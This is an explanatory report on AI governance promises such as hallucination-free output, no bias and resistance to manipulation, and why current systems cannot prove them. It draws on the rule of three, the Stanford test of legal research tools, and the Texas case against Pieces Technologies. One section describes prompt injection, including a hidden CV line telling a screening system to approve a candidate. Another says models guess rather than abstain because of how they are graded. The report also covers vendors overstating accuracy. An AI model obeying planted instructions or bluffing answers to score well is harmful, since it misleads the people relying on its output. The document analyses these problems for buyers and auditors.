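# AI governance commitments that current systems cannot guarantee

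## What these commitments are and what it would take to prove them

AI governance commitments are written promises about how an AI system will behave or how people will run it. Some allow no exceptions. For example, *The Thrust and Parry of New GenAI Warranties and Disclaimers*, by the US law firm Vorys, includes a promise for customers to request from a supplier of generative AI that the tool's output "will not contain legally actionable bias, patently false or misleading results, or hallucinations". A hallucination is output stated as fact that is false or that the system's sources do not support. This promise is a warranty, a contractual assurance that something is true of a product, with a remedy if it is not. No supplier can currently prove that it will keep this promise if its tool runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on large amounts of text and generates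 text in reply to prompts.

An absolute clause is a promise without exceptions. Vorys places a softer clause beside one, requiring the supplier to follow procedures "consistent with best practices in the industry", including some designed to prevent inaccurate output. This is an effort clause, which the supplier satisfies by trying properly, however bad the output. An article in the National Law Review offers buyers both types, which sound alike but commit the vendor to very different things. The vendor warrants that its training data is "free of any biases", and/or that it actively tests for biases and remedies them.

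A measurable control is a safeguard with a stated metric, test method, threshold and consequence, so that a third party can tell whether the supplier met it. arc42's *Grounded customer support answer*, a sample requirement for a support chatbot, has most of these parts. It requires a weekly evaluation of at least 500 representative question-and-answer pairs, in which the retrieved source passages must support at least 98% of the factual claims in the answers. ThoughtRiver's *AI Clauses* provides a model consequence: the customer may end the affected part of the service and get a refund if performance falls more than about 10% below the documented benchmarks and the supplier does not fix it within 30 days. Drafters can rewrite many absolute clauses in this form.

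### Where the promises appear

Contracts contain some of the bluntest wording. *Pro-Buyer AI Addendum* (Lutz, Rubin and colleagues, 2024) has the supplier warrant that its system will not provide any biased output or "cause any Harm", and defines harm to include economic loss to any person or company. According to Taft's *The Expanding Prevalence of AI Clauses in Contracts*, AI warranties now appear when one company buys another, even if the target's use of AI is minor, and insurers have begun to ask about AI before writing or renewing some policies.

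Governments buy AI on similar terms. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for US federal agencies, proposed that contractors make "commercial efforts to ensure" that their systems follow a set of "Unbiased AI Principles". One principle, quoted in Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026), is that the system must be a "neutral, nonpartisan tool". The June draft dropped the words about commercial efforts and kept "ensure", as Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* points out, so the requirement became absolute. The final rules take effect on October 19, 2026, according to Robles's *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (2026).

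Legislators have also drafted absolute requirements, such as true content in an early version of China's rules on generative AI and error-free data in an early version of the European Union's AI Act.

Companies also bind themselves in internal policies. Mountain Vector's policy includes the line "AI must not be biased or discriminatory", while under LTG's *AI Policy* (2025), staff "strive to develop" explainable models. Other commitments appear in advertising. In *A member AI you can stand behind refuses off-corpus questions*, the chatbot supplier CustomGPT offers professional associations an assistant that returns "the exact sources behind every answer". CustomGPT concedes on the same page that no responsible vendor claims to eliminate fabrication.

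The large AI laboratories make their promises in safety reports. Kaur (2026) notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that every major laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before releasing a model, as evidence that the model is safe enough. In nine such public documents, Kaur found only one result reported with exact counts of both harmful outputs and trials.

A buyer's lawyer may not mind that nobody can prove an absolute warranty. Morgan Lewis, in *AI Deliverables and Liability* (2026), sets out the customer's reasoning that the vendor chose to use AI and is best placed to test it, so a security hole introduced by an AI coding tool is no different from a human programmer's mistake. Lutz and colleagues go further and make the supplier liable even for "unpredictable behavior of the AI System's algorithms". On this view, the clause exists to settle who pays when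 something goes wrong. It may do that well enough, but it gives nobody a way to judge beforehand whether the system is fit to use, which auditors and regulators need to know.

### What a clean test shows

An absolute clause covers every output the system will ever produce, so one bad output refutes it, but testing cannot confirm it because a tester sees only some of the outputs. An LLM writes by drawing one token (a word or part of one) at a time from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can yield different answers on different runs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a single prompt has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, which is far too many to check. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) write in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* that training a model to behave well makes harmful answers rarer but seldom brings their probability to exactly zero.

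A test that finds no failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate. Suppose the system fails at a true rate *p*, and the tester draws *n* outputs independently and at random. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The bound is the value of *p* at which this chance becomes small, say 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

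This is the rule of three. The figure 3/*n* is the 95% upper confidence bound, the highest error rate compatible with the test result at that confidence level. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged surgeons who were reporting operations with no complications to use the rule, and stated it for *n* above 30.

If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, we can say only with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%. This means that a system with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass all 300 trials less than one time in twenty. A single failure among the 300 would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%.

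Showing a lower failure rate takes far more trials. Kaur calculates that a tester needs 299 prompts without a failure to support a rate of 1%, 2,995 for one in 1,000, and 299,572 for one in 100,000. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, is more than large enough to support a 1% rate, but a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would still get through all 520 without failing 59% of the time.

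In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), researchers had LLMs translate ordinary descriptions into SysML v2, a formal language engineers use to model systems, and sent the drafts back for correction until they conformed. All 604 cases ended without errors. The paper puts the failure rate below about 0.5%, with 95% confidence, for cases drawn from the same mixture of models and prompts, and rightly makes no claim about arbitrary inputs.

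*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of automated decision models, tests a promise that the violation rate is at most 5%. It counts the promise as kept if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is no higher than 5%, as broken if the lower end is above 5%, and as undetermined otherwise. If a supplier promised zero violations instead, testing could only find the promise broken or undetermined, because no finite sample can bring the upper end of the interval down to zero.

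### What breaks the rule of three

The arithmetic holds for random, independent draws from the system that people will actually use. AI tests rarely look like that.

The sample may not resemble real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar test set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On one measure of textual similarity, the test prompts scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against the real queries. If failures are concentrated in a type of request that users often send but the test hardly contains, a test with no failures puts no upper bound on the failure rate in use. Kaur notes that the comparison covers only ordinary traffic. Hostile test prompts could differ from everyday questions and still resemble real attacks, and there is no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

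The trials may not be independent either. Test writers often produce families of prompts from templates, and a model that handles one prompt in a family tends to handle the others. The standard correction divides *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average number of prompts per family and *ρ* is the correlation within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 300 prompts provide about as much information as 88 independent ones.

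What the tester counts also matters. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model, reported harmful responses on four of 328 prompts. But the testers had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card did not give the number of harmful responses. As Kaur notes, this makes it impossible to recover the rate per response, which mattered more to users because they receive responses.

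When the supplier updates the model, the old bound still describes the version that the testers sampled, and no one knows how much of it carries over to the new one. According to Venable's summary, the March draft of the federal clause accordingly required contractors to warn the government before material changes.

Hostile users break the rule most thoroughly, because they search for failures instead of sampling at random. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, every system the institute tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass. The time its testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, but several hours is still not much for a determined attacker.

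### Four obstacles to proof

A supplier may be unable to prove a commitment because the failure is too rare to measure, the criterion is undefined, reasonable criteria conflict, the property does not show in outputs, or an adversary adapts to whatever the test covered.

Showing by testing that a failure probability is very small takes very many trials, a finding that *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces to 1993. Kaur calculates that if the failure rate in question is below about 1.4 in 100,000, a test of at most 100,000 trials with no failures cannot even double the odds that the true rate is half that rate rather than the rate itself.

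Better methods can move that limit. In an illustrative calculation, Kaur assumes an attack procedure that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed attempt then gives as much evidence as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at a rate of one in 1,000. But the tester must know both percentages, and measuring the 90% requires a model already known to be unsafe.

Nazeri and colleagues steer a model toward harmful answers and add up the exact probabilities of those they find, which gives a proven minimum for the chance of harm. The method works for one fixed prompt at a time. A minimum above zero can disprove an absolute clause but cannot prove one. Researchers will probably learn to support claims of lower and lower rates of harm, but sampling will not prove that the rate is zero.

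An undefined criterion is the easiest obstacle to remove, at least on paper. Lawyers writing on LexBlog list ambiguity in how the government would evaluate the "Unbiased AI Principles" among their concerns. The definition also affects the measured failure rate, because a stricter judge finds more failures in the same model. Lutz and colleagues define biased output as output that disadvantages a person "without justification" on a ground that discrimination law prohibits. That is much better than "AI must not be biased", though somebody still has to decide what is justified. If the drafter defines that too, the clause becomes testable but covers less than the original seemed to.

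Careful wording cannot remove a conflict between reasonable criteria. Suppose a hiring tool screens two groups of 100 applicants, with 50 suitable people in group A and 20 in group B. In each group, it selects 80% of the suitable applicants and, by mistake, 20% of the unsuitable ones, so its error rates are equal. From group A it selects 40 suitable people and 10 unsuitable ones, so 80% of its picks are good. From group B it selects 16 suitable people and 16 unsuitable ones, so only half are good. An employer could equalize the quality of the picks, but then the error rates would differ between the groups. Equal error rates and equal quality of picks are both sensible readings of "no bias", but a tool that makes both kinds of mistake cannot meet both standards when the groups differ in their share of suitable people. This conflict is permanent because it comes from arithmetic, not from a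 weakness in current models. The parties can choose one standard and write it down.

Some properties of an AI system cannot be checked from its output. Lutz and colleagues require a supplier to destroy all copies of a customer's data when the contract ends, and Taft warns that public AI tools cannot guarantee deletion. A model that never repeats a customer's data may still have learned from it. Similarly, Texas Bar Practice's *Contract Considerations for AI Vendors* (2025) has a sample warranty that a person will be able to understand and explain the output, but a plausible explanation reads the same whether or not it describes what the model did.

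Human review is also hard to observe. A template policy from People Leaders rules out automated decisions that materially affect individuals unless a human reviews them, and the Scottish Government's *Principles for using AI* tells staff to review and validate outputs before using them. The approved output looks the same whether the reviewer read every line or clicked "approve" without reading it. Better evidence is available here, because an employer can keep logs, or plant known errors and count how many the reviewers catch.

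Adversaries are a harder case. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an LLM will read, such as a line in a CV telling the system to approve the candidate. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares this with SQL injection, an older attack on databases that programmers defeated by making the database keep instructions and data apart. An LLM doesn't keep them apart because it only predicts the next token from the text it has, so David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed the research in *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* and found that defenses tuned to fixed attacks often weaken when the attacker adapts.

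David C advises limiting the damage with ordinary software outside the model. If an LLM reads email from strangers, it should have no access to tools that a stranger may not use. A supplier can demonstrate this restriction far more convincingly than it can show that nobody will ever fool the model. A new design that really separated instructions from data might remove this obstacle.

### Ten common clauses

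In the table, quotation marks show wording from real documents. The wording on AI-text detection is illustrative.

| Commitment | Typical wording | Source of wording | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hallucination | Output "will not contain … hallucinations" | Vorys | Too rare to measure down to zero |
| Always grounded | "the exact sources behind every answer" | CustomGPT | Too rare to measure down to zero |
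| No bias | "AI must not be biased or discriminatory" | Mountain Vector | Reasonable criteria conflict |
| Neutral | "neutral, nonpartisan tool" | Venable, on the March 2026 draft | Criterion undefined |
| Error-free data | Training data is "accurate and complete" | National Law Review | Last errors too rare to find by sampling |
| Full erasure | "irrevocably delete and destroy all copies" | Lutz and colleagues | Does not show in outputs |
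| Cannot be manipulated by hostile input | Product claims to "stop" prompt injection | David C, as a claim to beware of | Adversary adapts |
| Always explainable | A person can "understand and explain the Output" | Texas Bar Practice | Does not show in outputs |
| All AI text detected | The tool identifies all AI-written text | Illustrative | Adversary adapts, by rewording the text |
| A human checks everything | No decisions about individuals "without human review" | People Leaders | Does not show in outputs |

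## "Hallucination-free" and "always grounded": legal research tools

Lawyers in common-law countries argue from past decisions, so a brief that cites an invented case or misstates the holding of a real one can mislead a court. Companies that began selling LLM research tools in 2023 had to reassure customers who had read about ChatGPT inventing cases, and several made absolute claims. LexisNexis, one of the two firms that dominate American legal research, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, a start-up that Thomson Reuters bought in 2023, wrote that its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts". An executive at Thomson Reuters, which also owns Westlaw, the other dominant database, said in February 2024 that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero".

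Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, collected these statements and found no published evidence for any of them. They then tested the tools in spring 2024. The vendors have since replaced or updated those products, so the error rates are out of date. How the tools failed is still instructive, because an answer could be what the vendor advertised and still be wrong.

### The Stanford test

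The researchers, most of them at Stanford University, publicly registered 202 questions before putting them to the tools, so that nobody could accuse them of picking questions the tools had answered badly. Eighty were general questions of law, some from bar exams. Seventy concerned law that varies by place or time, such as points on which federal appeals courts disagree. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 rested on a false premise, including one that asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from the owner of solar panels.

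They put the questions to Lexis+ AI, to two Thomson Reuters products (Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI), and to GPT-4 without a legal database. They graded the answers by hand. An answer was correct if it was factually right and relevant. A correct answer was grounded if its key statements cited legal documents that supported them, misgrounded if the cited documents did not support them, and ungrounded if it cited nothing. A hallucination was any answer that was incorrect or misgrounded. For example, an answer that correctly says the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, as support is a hallucination. Refusals and ungrounded answers counted as incomplete.

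Computer scientists usually use "grounded" in a weaker sense, to mean that an answer is faithful to whatever documents the system retrieved. A faithful summary of the wrong state's law would pass that test but not the Stanford one. A contract that promises grounded answers without specifying which meaning applies leaves the parties to argue about it later. Similarly, a Texas dispute over a medical tool's claimed hallucination rate was partly about what the rate measured.

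| Tool (spring 2024) | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) compares these tools with GPT-4, which hallucinated on 43% of the questions, so the legal tools did improve on a general chatbot. But Ask Practical Law AI matches Lexis+ AI in the last column only because it so often gave no usable answer. If these incomplete answers are excluded for each tool, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's remaining answers were hallucinated, compared with 44% for Westlaw and about 46% for Ask Practical Law AI.

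Grading took legal judgment, and the graders did not always agree. A fourth grader, working only from the written criteria, relabelled 48 answers and reached the same verdict on 85.4% of them. That is good agreement for this kind of work, but graders who differ on one answer in seven cannot reliably tell 98% from 95%. This is a problem for anyone drafting a clause like arc42's, which requires sources to support 98% of claims.

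### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study left out Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters objected, in a statement printed in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for a purpose it was not built for, since it searches how-to guides and not case law. LawNext (2024) pointed out that the "nearly zero" remark was about the Westlaw tool. The researchers replied that Thomson Reuters had refused them access to that tool three times. The company then gave them access, and AI-Assisted Research, which it had called the right product for the work, hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

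Thomson Reuters product head Mike Dahn raised a better objection to the updated results in a reply on the company's site. He suspected that the researchers had asked kinds of question that customers rarely ask, and he reported about 90% accuracy in internal tests on hundreds of real research questions, with two lawyers grading each answer and a more senior one settling disagreements. He may well be right about the questions, since Magesh and colleagues chose hard ones on purpose. They did not claim to estimate the error rate in everyday use, which only the vendors have the data to do. They wanted to find out whether retrieval had solved hallucination, and a modest number of clear failures is enough to show that it had not. Dahn's own figure supports the same conclusion, since a tool that is wrong a tenth of the time has not reduced its hallucinations to nearly zero. He also noted that the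 tool's home page had warned of occasional inaccuracies since its launch.

LexisNexis defended its promise by reading it narrowly. It told Legal Dive that "linked" means the user can open the cited document through a hyperlink, and that it could not validate citations without a link. On this reading, the company promises only that the cited case exists, not that the answer is right. LexisNexis added that its own data showed far fewer hallucinations and that a version released in late April 2024 fixed many of the problems. The researchers accept that their results do not cover that version. They also mention a 2024 report that Lexis+ AI had cited cases dated 2025, which would break even the narrow promise.

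The advertising has since become more careful. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* compares archived web pages with current ones. LexisNexis changed the title of a blog post from "Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations" to "Trustworthy Linked Legal Citations" and deleted the opening paragraph. An attorney had already quoted that paragraph to a US court to explain relying on the product, but was still fined $3,500. Harvey, another legal AI company, seems never to have promised hallucination-free output and instead published figures on its error rate.

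### Where retrieval fails

A retrieval tool goes through four steps between the question and the answer: search, selection, generation and citation.

In the search step, the software typically turns the question into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and looks for documents with similar embeddings. Similar text is a poor guide to relevant law. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI retrieved a source on "moral turpitude", a different concept. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it produced a real case called *Luther v. Locke*. The researchers think the search matched the word "judge" and the plaintiff's name. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations they found in Lexis+ AI and 20% of those in Westlaw.

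Selection determines which documents and passages reach the model. A passage may be on the right subject but lack authority because it comes from the wrong jurisdiction or from a case that a later court overruled. Lexis+ AI described a rule on vehicle searches from a California case, *Arturo D.*, as good law and cited in support *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overturned *Arturo D.* The tools did not show exactly which passages the model had received, so the researchers often could not tell whether selection had failed or the model had not used the passages it received.

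Even when the tool retrieves the right passage, the model can misread it. Errors of reasoning contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations. In *Robers v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that returning the collateral for a fraudulent loan to the bank does not count as returning any part of the money the bank lost. Westlaw's tool stated that it does, and cited *Robers* as authority. The case is real and addresses the right question, and a link to it would work, but it does not support the tool's statement.

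Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw's tool added citations after writing the text and left out any case that Westlaw marks as no longer good law. In one answer, the tool stated an exception from an overruled Missouri case and gave no citation for it. If they are right, a filter meant to keep bad cases out of the answer removed the lawyer's best chance of noticing the error.

### A case that exists and a case that supports the claim

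Software can check whether a cited case exists by looking up the volume and page number in a database and comparing the name it finds with the name in the citation. This comparison catches an error described in *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), where an AI-generated citation for "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas" gave the volume and page of *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

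Whether the case supports the claim is harder to determine. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that the answer depends on what the text says, the jurisdiction, the date, the court, the stage of the proceedings and the standing of the source. Competent lawyers can disagree about the answer, and in contested cases they are hired to argue opposing sides.

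Liu and colleagues measured how far AI can take over both kinds of check. They took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022, which were unlikely to contain AI text, and planted errors in half of them. They also added 300 AI-written summaries of what cases had held. GPT-5, working with search tools, caught 84.4% of the errors. It reliably caught nonexistent cases and mismatched names. It caught 83.2% of misrepresented holdings but only 52.8% of wrong page references, partly because page numbers are hard to get without a commercial subscription. It also raised many false alarms. Judging by its combined score, only about four in ten of its warnings were right. Newer models will probably do better. The system also found several citation errors that lawyers had made in the original briefs.

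A promise that every linked citation matches a real case in the vendor's database is close to provable, because the vendor can check every citation before the user sees it and block those that fail. Vendors still have to rely on sampling to back a promise that every cited case supports the sentence it is cited for.

### Tests since 2024

In October 2025 the benchmarking company Vals AI published *VLAIR*, a test of legal research on 200 US questions. It compared ChatGPT and three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with lawyers doing the research by hand. Half of the score depended on whether the answer was correct and contained no errors. According to LawNext (2025), all four AI products scored within four points of one another and equalled or beat the lawyers. They were weakest on questions that covered several jurisdictions (*AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research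 Accuracy, Vals Report Finds*).

This is a real change from 2024. It measures how often lawyers are wrong, which gives buyers a baseline that the Stanford study lacked. But it does not update the Stanford figures, because the market leaders are missing from it. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public. If vendors can withdraw after seeing their scores, the published results will tend to make the industry look better than it is.

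Court cases provide scattered evidence about the missing products. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) describes *U.S. v. Farris*, in which a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel in April 2026. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions a second federal case, from October, in which the person who wrote the filings admitted relying on Westlaw's AI for legal propositions without checking them. These cases show that errors still reach court, but not how often.

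Liu and colleagues measured part of the error rate for general chatbots by giving the same 92 drafting tasks to eight models, each once the free default in ChatGPT, and checking more than 8,000 citations. The share that were invented or misnamed fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the versions of GPT-4o from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The true error rates were higher, because this count excludes real cases cited for claims they do not support. GPT-5.1 is now an old model, but the rise shows that an error rate measured on one version may not be an upper bound for the next.

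### Does theory rule out a model that never hallucinates?

People often cite mathematical results as proof that hallucination is unavoidable. Each result depends on assumptions that a legal research tool may or may not meet.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves a lower bound on how often calibrated models hallucinate when they write from memory. A model is calibrated if the probabilities it gives to statements match how often such statements occur in the kind of text it learned from. Suppose the training text contains 10,000 statements about which judge wrote which obscure opinion, and 2,000 of them report a fact that appears only once in the text. The Good-Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, puts the chance that the next such statement will report a new fact at 2,000/10,000, or 20%. To be calibrated, the model must give about 20% of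 its probability to statements it has never seen. The training text does not show which of these are true, and far more are false, since each opinion has one author and hundreds of judges who did not write it. Almost all of that 20% therefore goes to falsehoods, and the model hallucinates about one time in five when it writes statements of this type.

The proof assumes that the facts are arbitrary, so that no rule would let the model work them out, and that plausible falsehoods greatly outnumber them. It also assumes that the model is calibrated, and if further training makes it less so, the bound drops by the same amount. Kalai and Vempala point out that the theorem gives no reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that appear many times in training, such as references to publications. So it does not explain why a chatbot would garble a famous case, and it has little bearing on a fact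 just retrieved for the model.

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) use a different argument to reach a broader conclusion in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They number all possible models and all possible questions, then define a world in which the right answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about something in that world. The argument is valid, but it allows the truth to be any computable function, however contrived, and counts any departure from it as a hallucination. It applies equally to any other computer program. A buyer needs to know how often a tool will be wrong about the questions lawyers ask, and the argument gives no indication of that.

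In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can say that it does not know. Their example, a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic, and declines everything else, never hallucinates. They think that models guess largely because of how developers grade them. Suppose a model is 30% sure of an answer. If a right answer scores one point and everything else scores zero, guessing averages 0.3 points and beats abstaining, so a model trained or chosen for its score will guess. If a wrong answer loses three points, guessing averages 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points, and abstaining is better. With that penalty, answering is better only when the model is more than 75% sure.

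Their example proves that a system without hallucinations is possible, but not that anyone can build one that also answers most legal questions. Such a system would have to reliably identify the questions it cannot answer correctly. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to 62% of the Stanford questions and still hallucinated on about one in six. But the argument undermines the claim that vendors could not do better. It also suggests that a contract with a maximum error rate should include a maximum refusal rate, because otherwise the supplier can meet the error limit by refusing to answer.

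Leading models now differ widely in how readily they guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, reports a "hallucination rate" on AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining, among the questions it doesn't answer correctly. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October) reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

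These percentages are the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of those it doesn't answer correctly, not out of all its answers. If two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, one with a rate of 50% gives 20 wrong answers and abstains on the other 20, while one with a rate of 4% gives only one or two wrong answers. A model that knows very little can therefore score well by abstaining. Still, a range from 4% to 59% among the best current models fits the view that guessing depends heavily on how developers train them.

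### "A human verifies every output"

When a vendor cannot promise accuracy, it usually relies on the user to check the results. Colbert, a senior vice president at Thomson Reuters, said that results from the company's tools "should never be used as a replacement for a thorough research process". Lawyers already have a professional duty to check what they file and face penalties if they don't, so the courts offer a good test of how well a rule that users must check works.

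Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that legal scholar Damien Charlotin's database of such filings contained 2,334 cases by late November 2026. It covers dozens of countries, the United States most thoroughly. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, counts 100 suspected and confirmed cases in the UK. Both count cases rather than sanctions, and many of the cases involve people without a lawyer, who may not know that a chatbot can invent a case.

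The number of cases has recently started to fall, though Liu and colleagues described steady growth in June. Charlotin's figures for 2026 show 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools, and thinks the total is small, all things considered. That seems right for invented cases, but citations to real cases that don't support the claim are harder for judges to spot and are probably undercounted.

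Some cases show that a penalty, or even a warning, does not guarantee that people will check their citations or act on the result. A federal judge barred a California attorney from a Massachusetts insurance case and ordered the attorney to pay up to $10,000 in costs over fictitious citations in three filings, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. Masnick describes lawyers for an American campaign group who were caught citing fake cases and then filed a corrected brief containing more of them. In Quebec, a lawyer told a man representing himself that four of his cases did not exist, but he filed them anyway. The Court of Appeal ordered him to pay his ex-wife $1,000, as reported in The Canadian Press' *Quebec man ordered to pay $1,000* (2026).

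Court records don't show how often review fails, because nobody counts the errors that lawyers catch before filing. Measuring that requires an experiment in which the researchers know where the errors are. In one such experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each mammogram was shown with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten of these ratings were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

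The most experienced radiologists rated about 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%. All of them were qualified to judge the mammograms unaided, and each had the image in front of them.

Checking a brief differs from reading a mammogram because a lawyer who looks up a citation gets a definite answer about whether the case exists. The experiment is more relevant to the harder task of deciding whether an AI's summary of a real case is fair, since the lawyer reads the case with the summary already in mind. Time pressure makes this worse. Liu and colleagues list several cases in which attorneys said they lacked the time to check AI citations carefully. An organization that relies on human review therefore needs to know its reviewers' miss rate, which it can measure by planting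 errors.

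## A hallucination rate under 1 in 100,000: Pieces Technologies and Texas

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarizes hospital patients' records, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate, and in September 2024 the two sides announced an agreement in which the company denied any wrongdoing. No court has ruled on the figure, and there is not enough public evidence to tell whether it was true.

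### What the company sold and advertised

The software reads a patient's electronic health record and writes a "working summary" in plain clinical language, which staff can open inside the record. According to Pieces Technologies (2023), doctors, nurses and care managers used the summaries for handoffs, ward rounds and discharge planning. A mistake in a summary could therefore reach people who had not read the notes it was based on.

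In the same announcement, from August 2023, the company said its product had generated more than 1 million summaries for more than 72,000 patients, with a severe hallucination rate below 0.1%. It also said that it guaranteed its low rate by contract and was on track for less than one error in a million summaries. A line at the top gives the rate as "<.001", which is 0.1% written as a decimal, but a reader who took it for a percentage would think the rate was a hundred times lower.

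The claims Texas objected to were at that lower level. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* lists a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000. These two limits are equal, and a buyer could not tell from the names whether a critical error was worse than a severe one.

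Other figures from the company were just as hard to interpret. Pieces Technologies' *Empowering Clinicians and Driving Clinical Workflows with Pieces Inpatient Platform* (2024), a case study of one hospital, reports that the software predicts discharges due that day or the next with a "73.7% adjusted success rate", compared with 20.5% for the hospital's manual process. The case study does not explain the adjustment.

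### The agreement and the company's reply

Texas relied on its Deceptive Trade Practices Act, a general consumer protection law that does not mention AI. In announcing the agreement, the office of Attorney General Ken Paxton (2024) said the company's metrics were "likely inaccurate" and "may have deceived hospitals". At least four major Texas hospitals were sending the company patient data in real time. The announcement contained no estimate of the true hallucination rate.

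According to *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (Bracewell and Syed, 2026), the state reads the Act as covering any deceptive public statement, even if no consumer relied on it or was harmed. On that reading, Texas did not need to show that a bad summary had hurt a patient.

The agreement is an Assurance of Voluntary Compliance, a written undertaking that resolved the matter without a trial. Whenever Pieces advertises a metric for its generative AI, it must clearly disclose what the metric means and how the company calculated it, or use an independent auditor. It must not misrepresent how accurate its products are. According to the HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, Pieces must also tell customers what types of data and models it used in training, what the products are for, what known or reasonably knowable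 risks they pose to patients and staff, and which misuses make errors more likely.

These terms last five years. The Act allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, as the National Law Review notes, but Pieces paid nothing.

Pieces objected to the attorney general's announcement almost at once. In a statement to Becker's Hospital Review (*Company resolves AI ad dispute with Texas AG*), it said the announcement "dangerously misrepresents" the Assurance and maintained that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. In a longer reply in Legal Newsline (*AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement*, 2024), the company argued that the Assurance does not mention the safety of its products and concerns only how it reported hallucinations, using a severity scale that had taken several years to build. It added that Texas could release it from the terms after a year.

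The company has a point, because the phrase "putting the public interest at risk" in the announcement goes well beyond a dispute about reporting. But the company's argument about safety is weaker than it sounds, because the Assurance requires it to disclose risks to patients.

### What the number would take

By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 requires reviewing about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and finding no severe errors. If the reviewers find one, the sample has to grow to about 474,000, and if they find two, to about 630,000.

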